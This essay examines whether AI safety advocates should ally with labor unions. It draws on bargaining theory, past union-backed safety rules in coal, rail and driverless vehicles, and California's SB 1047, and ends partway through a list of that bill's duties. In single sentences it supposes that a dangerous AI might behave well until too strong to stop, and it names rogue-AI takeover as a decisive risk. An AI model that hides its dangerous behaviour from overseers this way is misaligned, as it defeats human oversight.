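Sherman's career also illustrates the danger that worries Leicht. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language. An established union is probably a safer ally than a new protest group, because its officers answer to members and it has a press office.

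Some dispute that safety advocates need allies to make progress. *Best practices already exist* estimates that AI safety advocacy is about a hundredth the size of climate advocacy, and infers that each additional effort is unusually effective. If so, a safety group might gain more by hiring another lobbyist than by seeking an alliance with a union.

A more ambitious argument for the alliance is that both sides have the same opponent. The LessWrong user themayadecline, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, makes this argument in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026). On this view, any rule that meaningfully reduces existential risk will cut AI companies' profits, as will any rule that makes them pay for the jobs they replace, so the fight for AI safety is the same kind of fight against corporate power that labor has always led. The writer advises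 the Guardrails Alliance, which *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions.

However, sharing an opponent doesn't give unions and safety advocates a shared demand. An AI company facing both could settle with whichever asked for less. Leigh Phillips makes a stronger version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), where labor power and state regulation form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers. Unions would press employers at work while the state regulated the developers. The two efforts would support each other without having to divide up the provisions of a single bill.

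### Using job loss to win a ban

Under Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, workers would demand a ban on frontier research for their own reasons, so safety advocates could win without any influence over the coalition's agenda.

Sterri and Skjelbred were responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2025 that preventing small AI accidents might be a mistake. The three philosophers reasoned that accidents could frighten the public into banning dangerous research, so advocates should let them happen and then use them. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that useful accidents will come. A company can dismiss a small accident as a glitch more easily than it can explain away mass unemployment. A huge accident may come too late, and a dangerous system might behave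 well until it is too strong to stop.

Their argument has five steps:

1. AI replaces workers quickly in many industries.
2. The workers blame AI instead of themselves.
3. Labor movements organize that anger across borders.
4. They demand a ban on frontier research, and not only compensation.
5. Governments adopt the ban and keep enforcing it.

#### Speed and timing

Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan needs a sudden shock. If AI replaces people gradually, they expect new jobs to appear, governments to placate the remaining workers with small concessions, and those who lose out to think they should have retrained. In European Business Review's *How the EU Can Survive the AI Labor Transition* (2026), Amanda Coakley predicted a similarly gradual change, with AI taking over jobs task by task before eliminating them. She expected this to cause long insecurity but little sudden unemployment.

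The paper also counts the rational expectation of mass automation as a possible trigger, but forecasts alone have not been enough. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Yet in December 2026 Mills Rodrigo was still asking why American labor wasn't leading the fight against AI, and found that many unions saw reasons to back the industry. Actual layoffs could have more effect, since workers may discount forecasts from people who sell AI.

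Even a fast shock could come too late, because models may become dangerous before employers use them widely enough to cause a backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that mass automation should come before the most dangerous models, because frontier models are enormously expensive and investors will stop funding them unless each generation of products earns money.

The answer is only partly convincing. Developers need revenue or the prospect of it, but neither has to come from mass layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred also observe that businesses have adopted AI slowly, even though current models can already do a good deal of knowledge work. They take this as a reason to speed up automation, but it also supports the objection, because capabilities have advanced faster than businesses have put them to use.

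#### Solidarity across borders

Sterri and Skjelbred expect labor movements to coordinate internationally better than safety organizations, which consist of a small elite. Unions could do so and still coordinate poorly, since they have trouble agreeing on AI even within one country. In Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), Ginny Hogan described blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Workers in a country that hosts AI companies and workers in one that only buys their products would have a similar conflict.

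Anger may also be a poor basis for a treaty. According to a book review from the Independent Institute, the author Leigh argues that populism hinders action on long-term risks because populists distrust experts, institutions and international organizations. A ban on frontier research would need experts to define the forbidden research, inspectors to look for it and a treaty to bind other countries. Unions aren't necessarily populist in this sense, and many have long international ties, but the plan relies on a surge of anger.

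#### How long a ban would last

Sterri and Skjelbred prefer a ban on research partly because they expect that a ban on deployment alone would eventually fall, and that companies would then release much stronger models all at once. A ban on research would keep companies from stockpiling those models, but it too would last only as long as workers cared about it. If a government offered displaced workers income support and retraining, both of which the AFL-CIO has asked for, many of them would have little reason to care what happens in a research lab.

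Sterri and Skjelbred see this problem and suggest that in the short run advocates might have to resist policies that reduce AI's harm to workers, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. Safety groups would then oppose much of what unions want from AI law.

A ban that workers enforced might also hurt safety research. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that labor movements could come to see research on aligning AI with human goals as a step toward systems that would replace workers. They hope unions would instead learn to distinguish alignment research from research on making AI more capable, so that safety work could continue during the ban.

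#### The ethics of letting it happen

The paper argues that allowing automation is less bad than allowing accidents. Society already lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

But a firm that automates usually wants to save money, and would be just as happy if the workers it replaced found better jobs the next day. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy would fail if those workers found better jobs, because workers "need to feel the pain." The appeal to long-run benefits is also awkward in a plan to stop the technology's progress. Existing AI could still raise living standards under a ban, but workers would be suffering for a political result they had not chosen.

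Sterri and Skjelbred warn that, beyond lost wages, mass unemployment could help authoritarians gain power, make wars more likely, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. An authoritarian backlash would also make the international ban harder to get.

Trust is another problem. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that it is hard to lead workers against AI after doing nothing to protect them from it. They propose that some safety advocates speed up automation while others organize the people it hurts, but they leave open whether anyone could keep this secret. Union officials can read the proposal in a journal, and if a safety group is neutral on a layoff bill, they may reasonably wonder why.

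A milder version of the plan avoids most of these problems. Advocates could support job protections now and have a proposal for frontier research ready in case mass job loss comes anyway. They would give up control over the timing but would have some standing with workers when they needed it.

### Job loss as a safety problem

Hazra and colleagues count the loss of work as a safety problem, so they reject the idea that advocates have to choose between jobs and safety. Some people want the field to concentrate on catastrophes because the stakes are highest. Hazra and colleagues answer them with Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which damage to economies and institutions builds up until society can't cope.

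They also cite an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people influence society partly because society needs their work, and that they will lose this influence if AI does the work, even if they keep the vote. Leicht expresses a similar fear in *AI & Jobs*. He thinks institutions would handle the immediate aftermath of full automation quite well but would decay beyond repair once ordinary people had no leverage over them. He regards this as a longer-term problem.

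The main question is whether job loss leads to catastrophe often enough to deserve the same priority. Hazra and colleagues offer a plausible chain of events and an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, which caused great hardship but not a collapse. Their job figures are more modest than their conclusion. One study they cite found that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared.

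Even advocates who accept the argument would have to choose what to put in a bill. If lawmakers will pass only advance notice of layoffs or only audits of frontier developers, calling both safety measures doesn't help much with the choice. Hazra and colleagues also disagree with many safety advocates on some points. They doubt that slowing AI progress would work, because development would move elsewhere. They also want developers to publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

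### A bargaining example

The argument about junior partners mixes the question of how large a share the safety groups would get with the question of whether they would do better alone. A simple bargaining model separates the two. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that unions and safety groups can together get ten units of provisions into a bill. They can use each unit for job protection, which only the unions value, or for catastrophic risk, which only the safety groups value. Each side also has an outside option, which is what it could get if it left the coalition. Suppose this is 4 units for the unions and 1 for the safety groups. Apart, they would get 5 units in total, so the alliance creates 5 more.

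The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. If the unions get *u* and the safety groups get *s*, the partners choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their outside options:

(*u* − 4) × (*s* − 1), where *u* + *s* = 10

The product of the two gains is largest when they are equal, at 2.5 each, so the unions get 6.5 and the safety groups get 3.5. The product is then 6.25, compared with 6 for a split of 7 and 3.

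If the unions' outside option is worth *a* and the safety groups' is worth *b*, and the two add up to less than ten, the unions get (10 + *a* − *b*) ÷ 2. A group that improves its outside option by one unit takes half a unit from its partner, even if it never uses the option.

| Situation | Unions' outside option | Safety groups' outside option | Unions get | Safety groups get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
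| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Unions can win more alone | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Safety groups find other allies | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Automation weakens the unions | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the starting case, the safety groups are clearly the junior partner but still get three and a half times what they would have won alone. So McCoy and Sherman can be right to join even if Leicht and Hashim are right about the share.

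Leicht and McCoy disagree mainly about the safety groups' outside option. Leicht thinks the groups already have real public support for regulation and a high reputation among experts. If these gave them an outside option of 4, the split would be equal, but each side would gain only 1 from the alliance, and one embarrassing ally could harm the safety groups by more than that. McCoy thinks the groups would get almost nothing without organized allies. With an outside option of 0, they would get just 3 from the alliance, but they would be foolish to refuse it.

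Joining can also weaken safety groups' outside option. If they lose access to industry-friendly officials by working with unions, they will find it harder to leave, and the unions can ask for more next time. Safety groups would need the unions less if they had enough voters of their own to carry out threats like the one Guardrails Action made in October 2026. It warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

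Unions have several options outside the alliance. They can win protections through contracts and arbitration. According to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026), NewsGuild members won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two error-prone AI tools. Unions can also withhold election work. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, told the Mountain View Voice that union members would have little motivation "to walk precincts" for Governor Newsom if he would not engage with them on threats to their jobs. Hogan thinks public opposition to data centers has put the construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies directly.

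These options may not last. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* predicted that power would move from labor to capital as AGI approached, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer that doesn't need the strikers. In the table, this shift raises the safety groups' share. In practice it would not help them much, because weaker unions would probably bring fewer than ten units to the coalition.

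#### Side deals

Now suppose the two sides settle on a bill worth 6.5 to the unions and 3.5 to the safety groups, and a governor or an AI company offers the unions a separate law on jobs if they drop the bill. The unions do better by accepting any offer worth more than 6.5. If they accept one worth 7, they gain half a unit, and the safety groups fall from 3.5 to 1.

The safety groups could save the coalition if there were still time to change the bill. The offer of 7 would become the unions' new outside option, and bargaining would give the unions 8 units and the safety groups 2, more than either would get apart. Only matching an offer above 9 would leave the safety groups with less than they could get alone. So a side deal is most dangerous when nobody can change the bill any more, for example while it awaits a governor's decision.

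A side deal could be narrow. Axios reported that Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, has called for the federal government to require safety drivers in robotaxis. He has also grown closer to President Trump. An administration that wanted the Teamsters out of a coalition on frontier AI could offer them that requirement without regulating any frontier developers. Safety groups could also be tempted by a side deal, such as a strong federal law on frontier models that overrode state protections for workers.

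### When there is nothing to divide

The example assumes that each side gains only what the other loses. That might not hold for a pause on frontier AI. Suppose a pause were worth 6 units to unions that fear for their members' jobs and 9 to safety groups. Both would get the full value from the same clause, 15 units in all, so they would have no split to negotiate.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US describes his organization as a big tent that welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Similarly, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement holds together because its factions often quarrel but agree on the goal of limiting warming. But she wonders whether groups as different as those worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal.

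Even a pause on new AI models would benefit some unions more than others. Electricians could lose work building data centers. A typist or translator whose employer already uses AI might gain little, because existing models would stay in use.

Collective bargaining over data is another measure that might serve both sides. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, journalists, researchers and other producers of information negotiate jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. The producers could demand payment, limits on how the companies use the data, and reports on that use. Vincent, Prewitt and Li urge safety advocates to support the idea because it would keep a few companies from gaining too much power. They also predict that the arrangement would lead to better AI, so it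 would not suit anyone who hopes that expensive data will slow development.

Declarations don't require any division either. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* could list as many principles as its organizers liked, so no signatory had to give up one of its own to make room for another's. In a legislature, limited time and opposition restrict how many provisions can pass. If companies will tolerate one costly clause but fight two, the partners have to choose. But if the companies that oppose layoff notices aren't the ones that oppose frontier audits, or if nobody strongly opposes one of the two, both might pass.

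The model also treats the unions as a single negotiator, which they are not. The AFL-CIO can't commit its member unions to a bill, and union leaders can't always commit their own members. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who embraced AI faced resistance from rank-and-file workers. A company that wants to break up a coalition can therefore make an offer only to the union whose support matters most to the bill, instead of offering all of labor more than 6.5 units.

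## Comparable cases in coal, rail and driverless vehicles

The bargaining example uses invented numbers to show how an alliance could divide its gains. Unions in other industries have backed safety and environmental rules that also protected their members' jobs, and some of those rules are old enough to have a track record. Coal is the closest match to AI because the miners' union worked with a separate partner that had its own public cause. Rail and trucking unions have mostly made the safety argument themselves.

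### Coal miners and scrubbers

Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which harms people's lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat from the coal. Utilities could meet the limit in whatever way was cheapest. In *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Thomasian (1982) found that most utilities chose low-sulfur coal, which came mainly from the West, and generally avoided scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from a plant's exhaust.

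This worried the companies and miners who dug high-sulfur coal in the Midwest and East. In a 1980 article and then in their book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School described how these mining interests joined environmentalists in a "clean air/dirty coal coalition." Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and in 1979 the EPA issued a new rule that effectively required scrubbers.

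An example shows how this protected the miners:

1. A utility in the Midwest is planning a new plant. Local coal would release 6 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, and western coal would release 1 pound.
2. Under the 1971 limit, the plant can burn western coal without a scrubber. To burn local coal, it needs a scrubber that removes 80% of the sulfur dioxide. The utility pays for the long rail journey and saves the cost of the scrubber.
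3. The 1979 rule keeps the limit of 1.2 pounds but also makes every new plant remove a fixed share of its sulfur dioxide. The share is 90%, or as little as 70% if emissions end up below 0.6 pounds.
4. The plant now needs a scrubber even for western coal, although that coal was already under the limit.
5. Since the utility has to buy a scrubber anyway, it has much less reason to pay for the rail journey, and it buys local coal.

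Environmentalists wanted scrubbers for their own reasons. According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, a 1981 summary of Ackerman and Hassler's article, they saw scrubbers as a well-understood technology that every plant could use. They also thought scrubbers would keep the air clean in unpolluted parts of the West, where utilities burned low-sulfur coal anyway. But some also argued like the coal industry, including a Sierra Club spokesman who complained that eastern high-sulfur coal was "having a hard time getting a market."

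Environmentalists most wanted compulsory scrubbers together with a lower limit on emissions. Utilities and eastern coal interests opposed that combination, so the realistic choice was between compulsory scrubbers under the old limit and optional scrubbers under a lower one. The United Mine Workers and the National Clean Air Coalition lobbied together, and the second option was soon dropped. This fits the bootleggers-and-Baptists model. The coalition got the scrubber requirement that both partners wanted, but the environmentalists lost the lower limit, which would have hurt high-sulfur coal.

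Congress also openly wrote the miners' interest into the law. Section 125 of the act let the EPA bar a large plant that was breaking its pollution limits from burning anything but local or regional coal, if necessary to prevent serious local unemployment. The Environmental Law Reporter (1979) reported that a district of the United Mine Workers had joined a lawsuit over the clause on behalf of about 16,000 miners in Ohio and West Virginia. An appeals court upheld the clause in *McCoy Elkhorn Coal Corp. v. EPA* (1980).

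#### Cost and pollution

Ackerman and Hassler argued that the rule would waste tens of billions of dollars and could make the air dirtier in some populous areas. In the Midwest, where high-sulfur coal was cheap, utilities would scrub it instead of burning clean coal. Scrubbers also broke down often. Ackerman and Hassler thought washing coal before burning it was a neglected alternative. Washing removes 20 to 40% of the sulfur dioxide at much lower cost, according to Brady's (1982) review of their book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*.

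Another problem was that the rule applied only to new plants. By making them more expensive, it gave utilities a reason to keep older, dirtier plants running. *Political Pollution*, a review in Reason, stressed this point.

Thomasian's projections for the year 2000 support the complaint about cost better than the complaint about dirty air. They compare the scrubber rule with the plain 1971 limit and with a trading system, in which a new plant could exceed its limit if an old plant nearby cut its emissions by the same amount.

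| Rule | Sulfur dioxide from utilities (million tons a year) | Capital cost, 1980–2000 | Pollution control cost in 2000 | Western coal shipped east (million tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit alone | 22.8 | $14.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 151 |
| Scrubber rule | 21.0 | $33.4 billion | $14.1 billion | 127 |
| Trading between old and new plants | 21.0 | $14.7 billion | $10.8 billion | 149 |

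The scrubber rule lowered projected emissions, but each extra ton it removed cost $2,411. With emissions trading, utilities could have removed the same amount for about $550 a ton. The difference is roughly what the country would have paid for using the Clean Air Act to protect high-sulfur coal as well as people's health.

The EPA's Lowell Smith and his former colleague Russell Randle defended the rule in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They pointed out that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly criticized a 1978 draft, which would have required 90% removal from all coal. The final rule was more flexible and allowed a cheaper kind of scrubber. The EPA's modeling predicted that by 1995 the final rule would cut national emissions by 14% compared with the 1971 limit. In the Midwest, it would cut them by 3%, whereas the draft would have increased them slightly.

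Smith and Randle also disputed the cost. In the EPA's modeling, the final rule cost almost the same as a lower limit with optional scrubbers, and the difference in emissions was within the margin of error. They also thought scrubbers made cheating less likely, because a utility that has built a scrubber has already paid most of its cost, while one that relies on low-sulfur coal can save money by secretly burning cheaper coal. Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies, so he wasn't neutral, but the correction about the draft is important because Ackerman and Hassler's claim about dirtier air was much stronger against the 1978 proposal than against the rule the EPA adopted.

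The worry about old plants has held up best. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, compared coal boilers exempt from the 1977 requirements with boilers that were not. The exempt boilers ran about 800 more hours a year and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year. Bialek and colleagues estimated that the exempt boilers would have emitted a third less if the requirements had covered them. Lawmakers had expected old boilers to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40% of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018. A strict limit without compulsory scrubbers would have had a similar flaw if it had exempted old plants, but it would have been cheaper to meet, giving utilities less reason to keep those plants.

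#### Mining jobs

The rule helped miners less than its cost might suggest. Thomasian expected the West to produce 66% of the country's coal by 2000 even with the rule, up from about a quarter in 1979. Western mining was cheaper, and the West was building many power plants of its own. The scrubber rule would keep only 24 million tons of western coal a year out of eastern markets, when the country was expected to mine 1.9 billion tons.

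In the early 1980s, Congress considered a bill that would have forced the 50 dirtiest existing power plants to install scrubbers. In an article for Resources for the Future, the economist Paul Portney compared it with a plan that let utilities choose how to cut pollution. The flexible plan would have cut pollution by the same amount for $1 billion less a year and created 5,600 more jobs in mining and transport, but Illinois and Ohio would have lost 17,600 mining jobs. Protecting those jobs by requiring scrubbers would therefore have cost about $57,000 per job each year, and other miners would have lost work they might have had. Portney's figures came from a study for the Alliance for Clean Energy, which had also commissioned the paper behind his article, so they may be biased toward the flexible plan.

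In 1990 Congress chose emissions trading, which again let utilities switch to low-sulfur coal. By 2003 the country was producing more low-sulfur and less high-sulfur coal (Humphries, 2003, *U.S. Coal*). The president of the miners' union nonetheless told the Senate in 2001 that the union supported further cuts in sulfur dioxide "provided that the reductions are designed in a way that preserves coal miners jobs" (Roberts, 2001, *Testimony of Cecil E. Roberts, President*). A union might set the same condition if an AI safety group asked for its help with a bill.

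### Train crews

Freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Today the two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars and deals with problems. Rail unions want the law to require both. They argue that a second person can catch mistakes, take over some tasks in an emergency and leave the cab to set hand brakes. Railroads want to be free to run trains with one person, which would lower their labor costs.

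The dispute became more urgent after July 2013, when a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its crude oil exploded and killed 47 people. Later that year another oil train crashed in Casselton, North Dakota, where a larger crew kept the fire from getting out of control. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts how the federal regulator then changed its mind twice:

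- **2016:** The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions.
- **2019:** It withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on crew size.
- **2021:** A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal, partly because the regulator had not dealt with the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.
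- **2024:** The regulator issued a rule requiring two people on most trains.

The Association of American Railroads accused the court of rejecting "robust data" in its 2021 ruling (FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*). But the data had not shown that one-person crews were as safe as larger ones, because few American trains ran with one person and there was little to compare.

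The regulator gave several reasons for the 2024 rule. Some trains had grown to nearly three miles long, which made them harder to handle. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. The regulator also cited research on the mental demands of the work and crew members' accounts of close calls.

None of this measures what the second person adds. Most trains already had two people aboard while accidents from human error were increasing, so the increase can't be blamed mainly on one-person crews. Nor can the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, because that train had three people aboard, including a trainee. The derailment spilled toxic chemicals and intensified public attention to rail safety while unions were fighting for the rule, Reuters reported.

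The rule allows some exceptions to the two-person crew. Small railroads can keep their existing one-person operations and can start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials. The largest railroads can apply to use one person if they show that this would be "as safe or safer" than using two. They must submit a risk assessment, take public comments and then report safety data every year. If a few railroads do this, the regulator will be able to compare the safety of one-person and two-person crews, which it couldn't do in 2019.

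Six railroads and two trade groups sued, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2-1. The majority held that the regulator had acted reasonably and that the law does not require an agency to have conclusive statistics before it acts, but did not decide that two people are safer than one. The National Taxpayers Union objected in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for the rule. The engineers' union, the BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending a rule that the Biden administration had written.

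The rule mostly preserves existing jobs, because most trains already had two people aboard when it took effect in June 2024. Its effect on safety is still unknown.

### Human operators in driverless vehicles

The Teamsters union has asked for a similar rule for self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed its California truck bill in 2023, and lawmakers reintroduced it the next year as AB 2286, which California Globe called virtually a copy. In Teamsters Joint Council 7's *California Teamsters, Elected Officials Announce Reintroduction of AV Human Operator Bill*, a union leader said the bill would not ban self-driving technology but would put a trained operator behind the wheel. After Newsom vetoed AB 2286 too, the union backed a narrower bill. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025) describes it as banning driverless vehicles from delivering goods directly to homes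 and businesses unless a human operator is aboard.

The Teamsters have been open about wanting to protect both jobs and safety. The union called AB 33 "critical to protecting middle class jobs" when the bill passed its first committee (Teamsters, 2025). Two months later, it argued that automated driving was dangerous, citing recalls by the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. It also noted that Aurora, a driverless truck company, had put human operators back in its trucks after less than three weeks. Aurora said the truck's manufacturer had requested this, so the episode is weak evidence about how well the trucks drove.

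AB 33 included a process for lifting its restriction. The state's motor vehicle department would collect safety data, and legislators would review it before allowing driverless deliveries statewide (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, 2025). The Massachusetts bill goes further by also covering robotaxis. Its supporters include the State Police Association and a union of app drivers (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). In August 2026, the Teamsters sued several California agencies over their rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026).

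#### What the crash data show

Robotaxis now have a substantial safety record, most of it from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later published figures for 127 million miles, through September 2025, that showed a reduction of about 90%.

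There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. A higher estimate makes the robotaxis look better. The average human driver is also an easy standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars. Waymo's record also doesn't show that other companies' robotaxis are safe. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits after accusing the company of withholding information about the crash.

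Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the required distance is roughly three divided by the death rate:

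3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Even so, the evidence on injuries weakens the safety case for putting an operator in every robotaxi. It applies much less to trucks, which are heavier, take longer to stop and spend more time on highways. Professional truck drivers may also be safer than the average motorist.

The data also leave out the option the Teamsters want, an automated vehicle with a human watching it. This could be the safest arrangement, but people find it hard to stay attentive when they rarely have to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its human operator was looking at a phone. A fair test of the Teamsters' bills would compare driverless trucks with supervised ones on the same routes.

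#### A rule about blocked streets

Crash rates also miss some problems that driverless cars cause. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco led to more than 1,500 robotaxi stoppages, and some cars blocked fire trucks and ambulances. Emergency staff who called for help waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) attributes these figures to SEIU California, a service workers' union that sponsored the bill. Firefighters also supported it.

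The March 2026 version of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, but did not require anyone to sit in the car. It also required a technician to reach the scene within ten minutes of an accident or a call from emergency services. All the remote workers had to be in the United States and hold California driver's licenses, which would have affected Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The companies replied that a technician could not arrive within ten minutes on a highway where exits can be 60 miles apart.

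A version of the bill became law. It allows fines of up to $10,000 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires stronger support from operators starting in 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Fining companies for blocked streets is closer to a performance standard than requiring a person in each vehicle, because a company can avoid the fine by improving its software or hiring more people. The union's staffing ratio would have guaranteed jobs whether or not the workers kept the streets clear. It will also be fairly easy to tell whether the law works, because fire departments know when a car blocks them.

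### The BlueGreen Alliance

The coal coalition formed around one law, but the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club wanted a more permanent partnership when they founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006. Other unions and environmental groups joined, and they campaigned together for manufacturing, clean energy and safer workplaces. Most of their proposals promised both jobs and less pollution, so neither side had to give up much.

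By contrast, environmental groups and the Laborers' International Union took opposite sides on the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried crude oil from Canada's oil sands to the United States. The environmental groups wanted to stop it because of its effect on the climate, and the union wanted to build it. The State Department's 2014 review estimated that construction would provide about 3,900 years of full-time work, though only about 50 jobs would remain once the oil was flowing.

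The alliance itself took no position, but several of its unions joined the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council in supporting President Obama when he rejected the pipeline's permit in January 2012. The Laborers left the alliance within days. Their president, Terry O'Sullivan, condemned the environmental groups as "job killers" and was even angrier at the unions that had sided with them.

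The other founding partners kept the alliance going, and it outlasted the pipeline, which the developer abandoned in 2021 after President Biden revoked its permit. The alliance also campaigned for the clean energy subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. So a coalition of this kind can last for many years and survive the loss of a large union. But the alliance did not persuade the Laborers to give up work on a project that other members opposed, and it had no way to compensate them for doing so. Construction unions that build data centers would be in much the same position as the Laborers if an alliance on AI tried to stop construction.

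The fight's effect on the climate is harder to determine. The State Department's review concluded that companies would probably extract the oil with or without the pipeline, but environmental groups disputed this. Other pipelines, oil prices and railroads also affected how much oil Canada exported, so comparing emissions before and after the decision would not isolate the fight's effect.

### What carries over to AI

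The wording of the coal rule mattered more than the breadth of the coalition behind it. An AI bill requiring licensed professionals to review AI output could fail in a similar way if nobody checked whether the reviews caught errors. The railroad rule is better designed because it requires two workers by default but lets a company prove that one is enough.

Exempting old plants did lasting damage because a coal boiler can run for half a century. AI developers replace their leading models much faster, so a law that covered only new models would soon cover most of the important ones. Older models with public weights would be an exception, because people can keep using their copies indefinitely.

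Miners gained directly from scrubbers, but most union members don't stand to gain in the same way from rules for frontier developers. Unions are therefore less likely to distort a catastrophic-risk provision for their own benefit, but they also have less reason to fight for one when a governor threatens a veto.

AI differs from these cases most in the evidence available. A smokestack monitor can measure sulfur dioxide every 15 minutes, and Waymo can count crashes over millions of miles. Train disasters are rare enough that the same regulator reached opposite conclusions from a thin record in 2019 and 2024. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen or how much a rule would reduce them.

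Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence of safety. The yearly risk could still be as high as 26%, using the same calculation and confidence level that gave 275 million miles for cars. Even that figure assumes the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

Regulators can collect other evidence, such as reports of near misses, tests of a model's capabilities and audits of a developer's precautions. But a test can miss a danger, and a developer may disagree with an auditor about whether a near miss could have become a disaster.

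This makes the burden of proof especially important for frontier models, because the law's choice of who bears it may settle the outcome before anyone has examined a model. A railroad that wants a one-person crew can try a small operation, collect data and ask for permission to expand. But if a law required developers to prove that releasing a frontier model was as safe as not releasing it, they might never be able to, and regulators required to prove that the model would cause a catastrophe would probably fail too.

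## The record of California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have put much of the burden of proof on developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Many of the records survive, including successive drafts, committee analyses, letters and the veto message, so readers can compare people's explanations for why unions joined safety advocates with what the unions did.

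### What the bill required

The bill covered only very expensive models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power worth more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The safety duties would therefore not have applied to a model trained from scratch for less than $100 million, whatever it could do.

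Those duties concerned "critical harms," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but not harm caused by information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

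A developer would have had duties at each stage:

1. **Before training:** It had to protect the model from theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol, but could black out trade secrets and dangerous details.
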